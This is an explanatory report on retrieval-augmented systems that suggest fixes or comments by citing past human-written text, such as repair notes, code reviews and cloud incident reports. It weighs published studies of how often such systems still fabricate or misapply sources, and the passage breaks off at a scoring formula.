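# Retrieval-augmented suggestions that cite past human-written text, and whether citation prevents fabrication

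## How a system finds past human text and cites it in a suggestion

Programmers comment on one another's code, technicians note how they fixed a machine, clinicians answer patients' messages, and judges give reasons for their decisions. When a new case arrives, some AI systems search past writing like this and use what they find to suggest what a person should do or say, often citing the old text. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for relevant text and includes it in the input to a language model, which then writes the answer. In this report, the record is the collection of past human-written items, and a retrieved passage is a piece of text that the search returns.

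Language models sometimes make up facts, quotations and whole documents. Systems that cite past human text are meant to prevent this by tying each suggestion to something a real person wrote. Whether this works depends on how the program attaches the old text to the new suggestion, and some methods guarantee much less than a reader would suppose.

### History

The idea is older than language models. In the 1980s, AI researchers began building programs that handled a new problem by looking up a similar old one, an approach they called case-based reasoning. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described a four-step cycle in which the program retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution, revises that solution after a test, and retains the result for next time. In one of their examples, a physician remembers a patient from two weeks ago and applies the same diagnosis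 and treatment to the current patient. This works, they note, if the physician remembered the earlier patient because of important symptoms rather than hair color.

The shipbuilding division of General Dynamics used one of these programs to choose and adjust valves. Between December 1990 and September 1991, the program handled 20,000 non-routine problems and saved an estimated $240,000. Other companies ran "help desk" programs that showed the user the old cases without doing any reasoning.

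The name RAG comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, in which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) joined a search over 21 million short Wikipedia passages to a language model with 400 million parameters. Evaluators compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, one written with retrieval and one without, and found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and less factual in 7.1%. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) tested retrieval in dialogue in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. Raters found false or muddled content in 68.2% of a plain model's responses, compared with 7.9% to 21.5% for the versions with retrieval. These rates are not good estimates for current systems, because the raters were researchers in the same laboratory, they judged only 100 responses, and the models were very small by present standards. A still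 relevant finding is that the best version's rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8% when it received 25 passages instead of five.

### From an old repair note to a new suggestion

Suppose a factory has ten years of repair notes. A technician reports that a circulation pump cuts out on overload about ten minutes after each start and that its motor is very hot. The technician wants to know what to try.

Long before the report came in, the factory had stored its record as pairs, each joining the description of a case to what a person then wrote or did. In other fields, the pair is a code change with the reviewer's comment, or a patient's message with the clinician's reply. The system searches the first half of each pair for a match, then returns the second half. A pair need not include the outcome. Aamodt and Plaza pointed out that a medical treatment's results can take months to appear, and that until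 then the system has to mark the stored case as not yet evaluated.

Next, a program called an embedding model turns each stored description into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program does this once for the whole record and keeps the vectors in an index. When a new case arrives, the program turns its description into a vector too.

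The system then ranks the old cases by how closely their vectors line up with the new one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the vector of the new case and d the vector of an old one. The numerator is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Lewis and colleagues ranked passages by the dot product alone, which gives the same score when every vector has length 1.

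Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the new report's vector is (2, 2, 1). Note 4417, written four years ago, describes a pump that tripped on overload after ten minutes with a hot motor, and its vector is (2, 1, 2). Note 2093 describes a pump that hummed and would not restart, and its vector is (−1, 2, 2). All three vectors have length 3, so the report's similarity to note 4417 is (4 + 2 + 2)/9, or 0.89. Its similarity to note 2093 is (−2 + 4 + 2)/9, or 0.44, so note 4417 ranks first.

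The system puts the k highest-scoring items, the "top k", in the prompt along with the new case and an instruction to rely on them. The best k can be small. In *When More Retrieval Hurts*, Meng (2025) built a tool that writes code review comments using old comments as examples, and found that a single retrieved example worked best. Further examples repeated the first or steered the model toward different comments.

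Designers can add stages around this core. In *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort these additions into four modules: one rewrites the query before the search, one filters or re-ranks the results, one structures the prompt, and one corrects the answer. Many newer systems also search more than once. The model uses the first results to identify what is missing, then issues another query. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that this is useful because a pipeline that retrieves only once before generating cannot recover if that search goes wrong. The system in the pump example searches once, with k equal to 1.

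The model then suggests replacing the bearing at the drive end of the motor, because in note 4417 a technician found that bearing "dry and binding", replaced it, and got the pump running again.

Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, observe that standard RAG does not by itself connect an answer to its sources, so designers have to add a step that does. In a common design, each passage in the prompt carries an identifier, the model writes that identifier next to the sentence it supports, and a program turns the identifier into a link. Of the systems in the surveyed papers, 43% cite a whole document, 40% a paragraph, and only 12% a single sentence. Citing a whole document is precise enough for a short repair note but not for a forty-page judgment.

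### Three designs

The pump system writes new text with an old note in view. Two other designs are in use, and the three carry different risks.

The simplest design returns old text unchanged, as help desks did in the 1990s. A recent example is CommentFinder, which suggests comments from past reviews for new code changes. No model composes anything, so the text is certain to be human-written. But it was written about something else, so an old comment may name a variable that the new code does not contain. Meng considers this poor fit to new contexts the main weakness of using retrieval alone.

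Having the model write with the old text in view is meant to fix that, and it is the most common design. Of the surveyed approaches that draw on outside sources, Schreieder and colleagues count 58% that retrieve first and write afterwards. The model can drop the old variable name and keep the advice, but it can also carry over details it should leave out. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) describes a model's comment that used a term found in the retrieved comments but not in the new code. The paper rightly counts this as a success, but the same mechanism would carry over a part number or a dose that belonged only to the old case.

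According to *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026), most systems built on language models use past cases as examples in the prompt, to show what a good answer looks like. A model can imitate the form of an old comment without taking any facts from it. In that case, a citation to the comment would identify the source of the suggestion's style but not of its facts.

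In the remaining design, the model writes a draft first, and the system then searches for a passage to cite in support of each claim. This design accounts for 18% of the approaches in the same group. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes a variant that skips the search and traces each sentence's sources from signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns. Searching afterwards is hazardous because the system looks for passages that agree with the draft, which was written without relying on them.

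Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards across eight methods and four datasets, running all but one method on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Two annotators from a university library checked samples by hand. Citing while writing gave a bad source in 41% of cases, and citing afterwards did so in 37%. These figures don't show how often a good system invents a source, because "bad" covers both invented sources and real ones from outside the reference collection, the model was small, and the averages include methods with no retrieval. Adding retrieval made a far larger difference than the four points from timing. On a fact-checking dataset, the citation score of models that cited while writing rose from 27% to 77% with retrieval.

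### The argument for grounding

A model can take an answer from relevant text in its prompt instead of relying on memory. Lewis and colleagues showed this with 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. They asked their system who held each office, once using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and once using a 2018 copy. The system answered about 70% of the questions correctly when the copy matched the year in question, but 12% or fewer when it didn't. The answers were coming from the text, so replacing the text changed them without any retraining.

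Unlike an encyclopedia, a record of past cases shows what people did when they had to act, including workarounds that no manual mentions. A reader can also open and read the cited item, which nobody can do with the numbers inside a model. Much of the research on citation uses Wikipedia, web pages or official guidelines instead, and its results may not apply to past cases, because a guideline gives general instructions while a repair note records what one person did once.

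If the program accepts only identifiers of items that the search returned, it will reject any source the model invents, and no one will see it. This guarantee does not depend on how good the model is.

However, a model can still draw on its memory when it has the retrieved text in view. In the 2020 experiments, the system answered 11.8% of one set of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. This ability helps accuracy but complicates citation, since a true sentence from memory can end up next to a source that does not contain that information. A record of what people did also does not establish that they were right to do it.

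### Four tests of a cited suggestion

Any suggestion with a citation raises four questions: whether the source exists, whether the quotation is accurate, whether the source supports the claim, and whether it fits the new case. The answers are largely independent, and a program can answer some of these questions much better than others.

| Test | Name of the failure | What a program can do | What takes judgment |
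|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Fabricated source | Look up the identifier in the record | Almost nothing |
| The quotation is accurate | False quotation | Match the words against the stored text | Whether a cut changed the meaning |
| The source supports the claim | Unsupported claim | Estimate, with a known error rate | Reading the source against the claim |
| The source fits the case | Misapplied source | Compare recorded fields such as model, date or court | Whether the cases are alike where it matters |

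The first three failures are fabrication, meaning that the model made up content. A fabricated source is a citation to a document that does not exist. An unsupported claim is attributed to a real source that does not contain it; legal studies call such an answer misgrounded. A misapplied source is real and correctly reported but does not fit the case for which the system cites it, so it is not fabrication. A citation can also pass all four tests without having influenced the answer. Whether it influenced the answer is a separate question, called citation faithfulness.

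Checking that a cited source exists is easy when the system draws on a closed collection, but the open web has no complete list to check against. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten commercial systems gave as citations. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links neither opened nor had any trace in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive. The archive has gaps, so a missing page is strong evidence, but not proof, that the link was invented. All ten systems are old models by now, and the exact rates matter less than the paper's explanation. It says that retrieval from a known collection rules out invented addresses by design, but a commercial product may write an address from memory instead of copying one it visited. In a separate experiment, the researchers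 gave three models a tool for checking links, and the rate of broken links fell by a factor of at least six.

Checking that a quotation is accurate is nearly as easy, because a program can search the source for the exact string. The search cannot detect whether the quotation leaves out a qualification that follows it, such as a clause beginning with "unless".

Checking by program becomes unreliable when the question is whether a source supports a statement. The usual tool is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, and it makes mistakes. Rao and colleagues cite one checker that classifies support with 84% accuracy. Another picks the right source for a statement 68% of the time, but people manage 70% on that task, so part of the difficulty lies in the task itself.

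A record of a past action can support a claim about what happened, but not a recommendation to do it again. For example, a repair note can show that a technician replaced a bearing and that the pump then ran, but not that someone should replace a bearing today, because its author knew nothing about today's pump. The system adds that recommendation based on a similarity score. The gap between source and suggestion is narrower when the source is a guideline, because a guideline is meant to cover future cases.

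A suggestion's usefulness therefore depends on how well the retrieved case fits the new one, and older work handled this better than much of what came later. Aamodt and Plaza separated programs that match cases on surface features from programs that match on deeper ones. CASEY, a program of the second kind, diagnosed heart failure. It stored each patient's case with a causal explanation and looked up old cases mainly by the internal states that explained the symptoms, using the symptoms themselves only as a secondary index. Cosine similarity between two descriptions has no such causal layer, so if the descriptions mention only symptoms, the score compares only symptoms. Zhao and colleagues list re-ranking the results for relevance as one remedy for passages that are on topic but miss what the user needs. Re-ranking helps when the mismatch shows in the text, but often it doesn't show there.

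The case-based reasoning cycle also had a step for this problem, called "revise". *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) restates it for current systems as changing the proposed solution to suit the constraints of the new problem. Aamodt and Plaza also wanted the solution tested, and acknowledged that this usually happens outside the program, in the real world. A pipeline that retrieves, generates and cites has no equivalent step, so it leaves revision to the reader.

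In the pump example, note 4417 exists and contains the words "dry and binding" exactly as quoted in the suggestion. It also records that a technician replaced the bearing and that the pump ran afterwards. The suggestion is still wrong, because this pump's bearing is fine. A terminal on one of the three wires that feed the motor is loose and loses contact as it warms up. The motor keeps turning on the other two wires, draws too much current through them, overheats and trips. A dry bearing also makes a motor draw too much current and overheat, so the two faults look alike in a written report.

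The record contained the right answer in note 2093, where a pump that hummed and would not restart also had a loose terminal. In that case the contact had failed before the motor started, so the symptoms and their description were different, and the note scored 0.44. A program could have confirmed every word of the citation to note 4417 without getting any closer to finding the loose terminal. A technician measuring the current in the three wires would have found it in a few minutes.

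Suppose that the technician trusts the suggestion instead. While the technician fits the new bearing, the terminal cools and makes contact again. The pump starts and appears to run normally for five minutes, so the technician closes the job with a note that a new bearing fixed an overload trip. The system keeps the note, and the next time a pump trips on overload with a hot motor, the search will return two real notes that support replacing the bearing.

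## Code review comments modelled on past reviews

In most software teams, a second programmer reviews each change before it joins the main program. The reviewer reads a diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes, and comments on anything that needs fixing. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation* cites studies in which developers spent about six hours a week on reviews and waited 15 to 64 hours for comments on their own code. Reviews leave a large record of comments, each attached to the code that prompted it. Researchers have used this record to automate the task, with programs that suggest the comment a human reviewer would make on a new change.

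The main research systems write review comments without citing past reviews, so research on them tests only whether a model makes things up less often when it is given past human text, not whether citation prevents fabrication.

### Copying an old comment or imitating it

CommentFinder, the tool that returns old comments unchanged, represents a piece of code by the words and symbols in it. It ranks old code by cosine similarity, re-ranks the top results by how well the order of the symbols matches, and returns the comment attached to the best match. In the tests in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation*, CommentFinder reproduced the human comment exactly in 2.8% of cases, while five trained models working without retrieval each did so in at most 1.7%.

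The same paper shows how copying fails. A new method returned a type called ReadOnlyArrayInterface, and the human reviewer wanted ReadOnlyArray instead. The most similar old method handled dictionaries, so the copied comment gave the right kind of advice but told the developer to return the wrong type, ReadOnlyDictionary.

Meng tested three search methods for RARe, the tool that writes new comments using old ones as examples. The first compares the new code with old code by cosine similarity. The second also re-ranks those results by the order of their symbols. The third compares the new code directly with the old comments, using two embedding models trained to give a piece of code and its comment similar vectors.

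The tests used two public datasets. CodeReviewer has about 118,000 training examples from GitHub in nine programming languages, stored as diffs. The Tufano dataset has about 134,000 examples, all in Java, stored as code snippets. Searching the comments directly worked best on CodeReviewer, and the re-ranked code search worked best on Tufano, so Meng used those two search methods in the main experiments.

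RARe's short prompt introduces the old comment as "an example code review" and instructs the model to output only a concise review of the new code. It doesn't include the code that the old comment was about, so the model cannot determine why the earlier reviewer objected or whether the objection applies to the new code. In the CodeReviewer experiments, the search didn't use the old code either.

### How much a random example helps

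Meng scored the results mainly with BLEU-4, which measures how many words and short phrases a generated comment shares with the human one:

BLEU-4 = BP · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the fraction of the generated comment's words that also appear in the human comment, p₂ is the same fraction for two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. BP is a penalty for comments that are too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, and low scores are normal for this task because two reviewers rarely use the same words.

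The first five rows of this table are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, without any extra training.

| Past reviews used | CodeReviewer | Tufano |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.84 | 5.12 |
| One chosen at random | 11.29 | 10.88 |
| The best match | 12.32 | 12.96 |
| The three best matches | 11.76 | 11.74 |
| The five best matches | 10.81 | 10.80 |
| CommentFinder (copies a comment, no model) | 9.47 | 12.71 |

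The best match more than doubled the score on both datasets, but so did a random review. On CodeReviewer, the best match added 6.48 points and a random review added 5.45, or 84% as much. On Tufano, the best match added 7.84 points and a random review added 5.76, or 73% as much.

A random review shows the model what a review looks like, even though it contains no evidence about the new code. Without an example, the models often described what the code did, while human reviewers in these datasets wrote short criticisms. Most of the gain in BLEU may therefore come from matching the reviewers' style.

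Another of Meng's measures, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that two comments share in the same order. On CodeReviewer, the score was 3.18 without an example, 6.41 with a random one and 6.43 with the best match, so choosing a relevant review instead of a random one made almost no difference. On Tufano, the best match did help, scoring 8.67 against 6.66 for a random review. CommentFinder also comes close to RARe's BLEU score on Tufano, which suggests that old comments are easier to reuse when all the code is in one language.

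Extra training on the datasets gives mixed evidence on whether examples help only by showing the style of a review. The training should teach a model that style, so an example should add less. Consistent with this, retrieval raised the trained Llama model's score on CodeReviewer only from 8.82 to 9.05. But the trained model also scored lower than the untrained model given a random review, which would be odd if style were all that mattered.

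Meng also had two experienced software engineers judge 100 comments per dataset for each version of the model. They rated 88 of the comments the untrained Llama model wrote without retrieval on CodeReviewer, and 85 on Tufano, as incorrect, meaning irrelevant, generic or misleading. With the best-matching review in the prompt, the counts fell to 55 and 45, but only one comment on CodeReviewer and three on Tufano made the same point as the human reviewer. The other useful comments made different but reasonable points.

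The engineers did not judge comments written with a random example, so it's unclear how much of this improvement came from relevance. That comparison would be the most informative next test. If random examples reduced the number of incorrect comments nearly as much, the content of the old reviews would explain little of the improvement.

### More examples, and the code behind them

In Meng's tests, adding examples lowered the BLEU score so much that five well-matched reviews did worse than one random review on both datasets.

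RAG-Reviewer, the system in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation*, showed the opposite pattern on the Tufano dataset. The share of its comments that exactly matched the human's rose from 1.39% with no examples to 2.56% with one and 2.90% with eight. Several differences between the two systems could explain this. RAG-Reviewer's models had extra training on prompts that contained retrieved examples, so they had practice choosing among them. Their input also included the code that each old comment was about.

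The paper tested the second difference. Including the old code improved both BLEU and exact matches for all five models, with BLEU gains of 0.4 to 1.8 points, even though it left room for far fewer examples. The models could read 512 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. After a new snippet of average length, that leaves space for about 13 comments alone, but only one average pair of code and comment.

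A single retrieved example can also lack the relevant advice. In one test, the new code could leave a file open after an error, and the human reviewer suggested "try with resources", a Java feature that closes files automatically. The top-ranked old comment was an unrelated remark about error output, which CommentFinder copied. RAG-Reviewer recommended "try with resources", which appeared in the comments ranked 10th, 16th and 20th. RARe's best setting would have given the model only the unrelated remark.

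Human judges rated 50 of 100 RAG-Reviewer comments incorrect, compared with 57 for CommentFinder and 54 for an older model without retrieval. With samples this small, those differences could easily be due to chance.

*LAURA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3. Its system searches 298,494 old changes and gives the model one or two of them with their review comments, along with the new change's description and some of the surrounding code. Four developers judged the results on 384 changes. With GPT-4o, 42.2% of the comments matched at least part of what the human reviewer had said. When the researchers removed the old reviews and kept everything else, this fell to 37.8%.

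The old reviews had no visible effect on how often the model's comments were misleading. The judges rated three of 384 comments (0.8%) as misleading with the reviews, and the same number without them. The true rate could be higher, because about 57% of the full system's comments were rated "uncertain", meaning that they raised a different issue from the human's comment and contained no error that the judges could see. The changes came from a pool of 1,807 projects that the judges didn't know in detail, so some of these comments could describe invented problems.

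Zhang and colleagues also found that when they removed the detailed instructions from the prompt, the model sometimes commented on the old code instead of the new code, a mistake that only retrieval can cause. Such a comment could accurately criticize the old code and still be false about the change under review.

### What word overlap misses

One of Meng's examples shows that a BLEU score is a poor measure of whether a comment is true. A Java method removes a departing client from a list. The removal happens inside a "synchronized" block, which stops two parts of a program from running the protected code at the same time. The human reviewer wrote, "This synchronization seems unnecessary?" The retrieved comment was about different code, and its author wrote that they could see no other method that the synchronization would prevent from running at the same time.

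Without retrieval, a model called CodeGemma-7B only described the method. With the old comment in its prompt, it wrote, "The synchronized block is not necessary." The human reviewer had raised the same point as a question, so retrieval worked by the benchmark's measure. But the old comment was about the other methods in a different program. CodeGemma was given only one method of the new program, which doesn't show whether other code changes the list of clients at the same time. If it does, removing the block would introduce a bug. A link to the old comment would lead to a real review about synchronization, but that review could not support the model's claim.

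BLEU scores are almost useless for this example. The model's correct guess scored 12.3, barely above the 11.5 for the plain description. It shares no whole word with the human comment, so its score presumably comes from the small amounts that scoring programs add to avoid zeros. A version of the model with extra training repeated the code and scored 23.3.

In another of Meng's examples, a wrong comment received a high score. The code fetched a task and checked that it existed, but not that it had an ID. The retrieved comment contained the missing check. The model, a trained version of Llama, instead generated a request for a check that the task existed, which the code already had. This comment scored 34.2, against 4.2 for the version without retrieval. The old comment did steer the model towards missing checks, and Meng presents the case as a success for that reason.

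### Counting false comments

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, measured how often models make things up by comparing each review comment with the code. They used 264 changes from the CodeReviewer dataset and comments from three small models trained on it. They classed 42.8% to 47.0% of the comments as hallucinated. One of these was an instruction to replace the name "orderPathKey", which did not appear anywhere in the change.

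The definition of hallucination here is broader than fabrication. For two of the models, about a sixth of all comments counted as hallucinated because they did something other than review the code, such as summarize the change. Comments that conflict with the code, the category closest to fabrication, made up 24% to 27%. The annotators also couldn't judge 22% to 43% without knowing the project, so the true rate could be higher.

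BLEU was nearly useless for detecting hallucinated review comments. Given one hallucinated comment and one sound one, picking the lower-scoring comment as the hallucination would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The model with the best BLEU score also had the highest hallucination rate.

None of these models used retrieval, so the study provides a baseline but doesn't test whether past reviews help. Its categories suggest that an example of a real review should discourage summaries, because it shows the model how a criticism is written. But there is no obvious reason it would stop a model from naming a variable that isn't in the code. Retrieval could therefore lower the overall hallucination rate without preventing most fabrication.

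Larger models did better in a study at the software company Atlassian. Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluJudge*, checked 143 comments that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder wrote on the company's internal code, and found that 32 (22%) made at least one claim unsupported by the diff. The paper gives the example of a comment that warned of SQL injection, an attack through database queries, on a change that contained no queries. Some of the 32 may have been true, since a correct remark about code outside the diff would also count as unsupported. All three models are now well behind the best available, and the study did not compare results with and without past reviews.

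The researchers then tested LLM judges on the same comments. The best judge reached an F1 score of 0.85, which combines the share of its warnings that were right with the share of bad comments it caught. The judges' practical value is less clear, because developers liked the comments that passed only slightly more often. They gave a thumbs-up to 66% of the comments they rated in production, and to between 67% and 72% of those that passed, depending on the judge.

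Figures from working software teams show how often developers want the suggestions, not how often the suggestions are true. In *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (2024), Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues gave 59 reviewers at Mozilla and the game company Ubisoft a GPT-4o assistant that drew on either related code or similar past comments. Mozilla reviewers accepted 8.1% of its comments and marked another 14.6% as valuable, while Ubisoft reviewers accepted 7.2% and marked another 20.5% as valuable. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) summarizes research on 31,073 comments by the commercial tool CodeRabbit, of which developers rejected 56.3%. They rejected some as false alarms and others as redundant or outside the scope of the change.

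*Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes a more recent system, DesignLore, which tries to check whether an old criticism applies before using it. DesignLore searches a collection of past design decisions for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For each candidate, an AI agent traces the affected code in the current version and looks for the conditions that made the old decision apply, such as how long an object stays in memory. It drops the cases that don't fit and writes comments from the rest. The agent can misread the code, but it can at least inspect it. For the synchronized method, it could search the program for anything else that changes the list of clients.

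## Fixes for tickets and cloud outages suggested from past repairs

When an online service fails, an automatic monitor or a customer opens an incident report, and the company alerts an on-call engineer. The report often contains little more than a title and a short summary of the symptoms. The engineer has to find the underlying fault, called the root cause, and a way to restore the service, called a mitigation, such as undoing a recent change. Engineers often add both to the report afterwards, so a large company's old reports show how people dealt with thousands of earlier failures.

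As in the pump example, a system that uses this record searches it by the new incident's title and summary, then suggests a cause or a fix. It faces the same problem, since different faults can produce the same symptoms. Engineers tell these faults apart by checking logs and measurements, most of which are not in the incident report.

Much of the published research comes from Microsoft. These studies show how often models make things up when given past cases, and what changes when the models also get facts about the current case. The studies did not test citations.

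### From training on old incidents to searching them

In the first large study, *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) drew on 44,340 incidents from 1,759 Microsoft services. They fine-tuned several versions of GPT-3, training them further on old incidents and their causes or fixes. The models did not search the old reports. They also could not cite the report behind a suggestion, because training on the reports only adjusts a model's internal numbers. The company also has to repeat the training as its services change.

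The researchers asked 25 engineers to rate suggestions for incidents they had recently resolved. For each GPT-3 model, the engineer picked the best of up to five suggestions and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. The two largest models averaged 2.88 and 2.56 for causes, and 3.04 and 3.16 for fixes. These scores are generous, because an engineer in the middle of an outage doesn't yet know which of five suggestions is best.

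Word-overlap scores were as misleading here as in code review. CodeBERT, a much smaller model, produced only two different fixes for 1,780 test incidents. It still got a higher BLEU score (6.02) than Davinci (5.54), one of the two largest models, but the engineers rated its fixes at 1.52 and Davinci's at 3.04.

Microsoft researchers then replaced fine-tuning with retrieval, putting similar past incidents in the model's prompt as examples. In *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of doing this with GPT-4 and a record of about 102,000 incidents. The first gave the model ten similar incidents. The second used the same search and told the model to think step by step. The third was an agent that wrote its own search queries, read the results and decided what to do next.

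Two of the researchers compared the answers with the causes engineers had recorded. The table shows how many of the 97 answers were of each kind.

| Answer | Ten past incidents | With step-by-step reasoning | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cause, no made-up facts | 28 | 37 | 34 |
| Right cause, with made-up facts | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong cause, with made-up facts | 29 | 11 | 4 |
| Wrong, with no clear reason for the error | 19 | 27 | 8 |
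| No cause named, for lack of evidence | 11 | 19 | 39 |
| Reasoning or search error | 0 | 2 | 12 |

GPT-4 made up facts in 40% of its answers when it was shown ten real incidents. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 12%, and the agent reduced it to 4%. Because GPT-4 is far behind current models, the differences between these rates are more informative than the rates.

When the model got the cause right but made something up, the invention was usually a repair, such as a claim that engineers had restarted the affected servers. Old reports often end by describing a repair, so the model may have been copying their form. This would be a harmful version of the imitation seen in code review, where the model mainly learned from an old comment what a review looks like.

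The versions that made up fewer facts did not find more causes. The ten-incident and step-by-step versions each found the right cause 38 times, and the agent found it 34 times. Step-by-step reasoning produced 18 fewer wrong answers with made-up facts, but eight more wrong answers with no clear reason for the error. Many of these were too vague to be useful, and others were plausible given the old incidents but wrong for the new one. The agent's low rate of made-up facts came largely from declining to answer, which is probably better for an engineer than a confident wrong answer. One engineer in the 2023 study worried that a wrong suggestion could make an investigation take longer.

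The agent did have one advantage in judging which old incidents were relevant. It solved four incidents that the other two versions got wrong, and in all four it had rejected old incidents that used similar words but described a different problem.

### Adding facts about the present incident

Ahmed and colleagues ran an early test of whether more information about the current failure helps. They gave their models the true root cause and asked only for the fix. On 166 incidents, their best model's BLEU score rose from 6.8 to 8.6. Two of the other three models improved less, and the third didn't improve. The engineers didn't rate these suggestions, so it's unclear how much more useful they were.

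Goel, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *X-lifecycle Learning for Cloud Incident Management using LLMs*, studied 353 incidents in the service behind Microsoft Teams. About half began with a failure in another service that it depends on. Their system gave GPT-4 five similar past incidents and added information that an engineer would have from the start, namely a list of the services it depends on and what each one does.

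The model had to classify whether another service caused each incident. With only the new incident's details, it scored 0.40 on F1, the measure used for the LLM judges at Atlassian. Adding past incidents lowered this to 0.16, and adding the list of services raised it to 0.58. The comparison suggests that similar past cases can mislead a model that lacks basic facts about the present one. Even 0.58 is a poor result, because when about half the incidents are dependency failures, a program that always answered "yes" would score about 0.67 on the usual definition of F1.

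Three of the researchers also rated the suggested causes for 30 incidents on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.27 with neither addition, 2.67 with past incidents, 2.63 with the list of services, and 2.77 with both. Adding the list to past incidents therefore raised the average by 0.10, which is too small to mean much with 30 incidents. A large improvement would have been surprising, because the list shows what could have failed but not what did.

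Checking what failed requires measurements from the running system. Roy and colleagues spent four weeks with a team at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, building an agent that could query the team's databases. In one type of incident, a monitor reports that a setting on a group of servers no longer matches its central value. If no customers are using the servers, it is a false alarm. Otherwise, an engineer has to find the affected servers and start a repair job. The incident report doesn't show whether customers are using the servers now, and old reports cannot supply that information.

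The agent read the team's instructions, adapted a sample query and ran it. It consistently recognized false alarms, and it corrected its own queries when they failed. When customers were affected, it could not reliably complete an extra filtering step, and engineers had to intervene. On more complex incidents it completed only one or two checks before reaching its limit of 20 actions. The demonstration covered a few incidents and reported no success rates. Newer agents should be able to go much further.

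The same researchers tried to get some of this benefit from the record by adding the discussions engineers had while working through old incidents, but this made no clear difference. They suggest that much of the useful discussion reports the results of checks, which a model cannot repeat on a new incident without access to the same tools.

### A public test of suggested causes and fixes

Outsiders could not repeat the Microsoft experiments because the incident data was private. In October 2026, Tran, Ha and colleagues released a public alternative, *CloudIR-Bench*, with 950 incident reports that Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian had published after outages. The researchers removed summary sentences that gave away the cause or the fix.

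They then hand-checked the answers that GPT-4.1 and two open models with 32 billion parameters gave for 125 incidents. The models were not given past incidents. About 26% of the suggested causes and about 26% of the fixes were right, but most of the right answers lacked details. Made-up facts appeared in 23% of the causes and 49% of the fixes. All three models are well behind the best available, so these figures are a baseline for the task, not an estimate of what current systems can do.

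In a separate experiment, Tran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 the five most similar past incidents. They measured the results with automatic scores, including BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts rather than their exact words. The gains were modest, and larger for fixes than for causes. On GitHub incidents, for example, GPT-4.1's score rose from 76.9 to 80.3 for fixes and from 79.8 to 80.9 for causes.

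One possible reason is that operators reuse the same few fixes, such as undoing a change or restarting a server, for many different faults. The examples may also have shown the model how engineers phrase a fix. Testing with randomly chosen incidents, like Meng's comparison with random code reviews, would help separate the two explanations.

The benchmark's example shows why the scores need this kind of check. In July 2022, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, prevented Google's customers from attaching files to support requests. The model instead attributed the failure to a problem with "the backend service, API, or database" that handled uploads. Its answer scored well because it repeated the symptom, which was already in the summary. Recorded causes often have the form "A failed because of B", so a model's answer can match half the sentence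 even if it gets B wrong.

### Whether the problem has happened before

An old fix is most useful when the same problem returns, so the value of suggesting past fixes depends on how often incidents recur. Pan, Ravva and colleagues (2026) state in *TSG Suggester* that a large share of cloud incidents repeat known failures, but they don't give a percentage.

The Microsoft studies' closest figure to a rate of recurring problems comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who collected 123,953 recorded causes and had 57,520 left after removing exact duplicates, a reduction of 54%. But a severe outage can trigger hundreds of reports with the same recorded cause, so many of the duplicates described a single event rather than a recurring problem. Exact matching also misses repeats that engineers described in different words. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 54%. Measuring it would require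 grouping the reports by event, then counting how many events had the same cause as an earlier one.

For known problems, a team may already have a troubleshooting guide that lists the symptoms, the checks to run and the steps to take. TSG Suggester, which a Microsoft team described in September 2026, searches for the guide that applies and returns a ranked list. It doesn't write a fix, so the main risk is that it suggests a real guide that doesn't apply. Engineers write these guides for future incidents, usually after solving the problem themselves.

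Finding the right guide is difficult because the two texts describe different things. An incident report might mention slow responses in one region, while the guide tells the reader to query a particular table. The system therefore uses a language model to rewrite each section of a guide as a description of the problem it solves. It also extracts specific names, such as services and error codes, and scores each guide with this formula:

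score(I, T) = α · max cos(e(I), e(n)) + (1 − α) · m(E_I, E_T)

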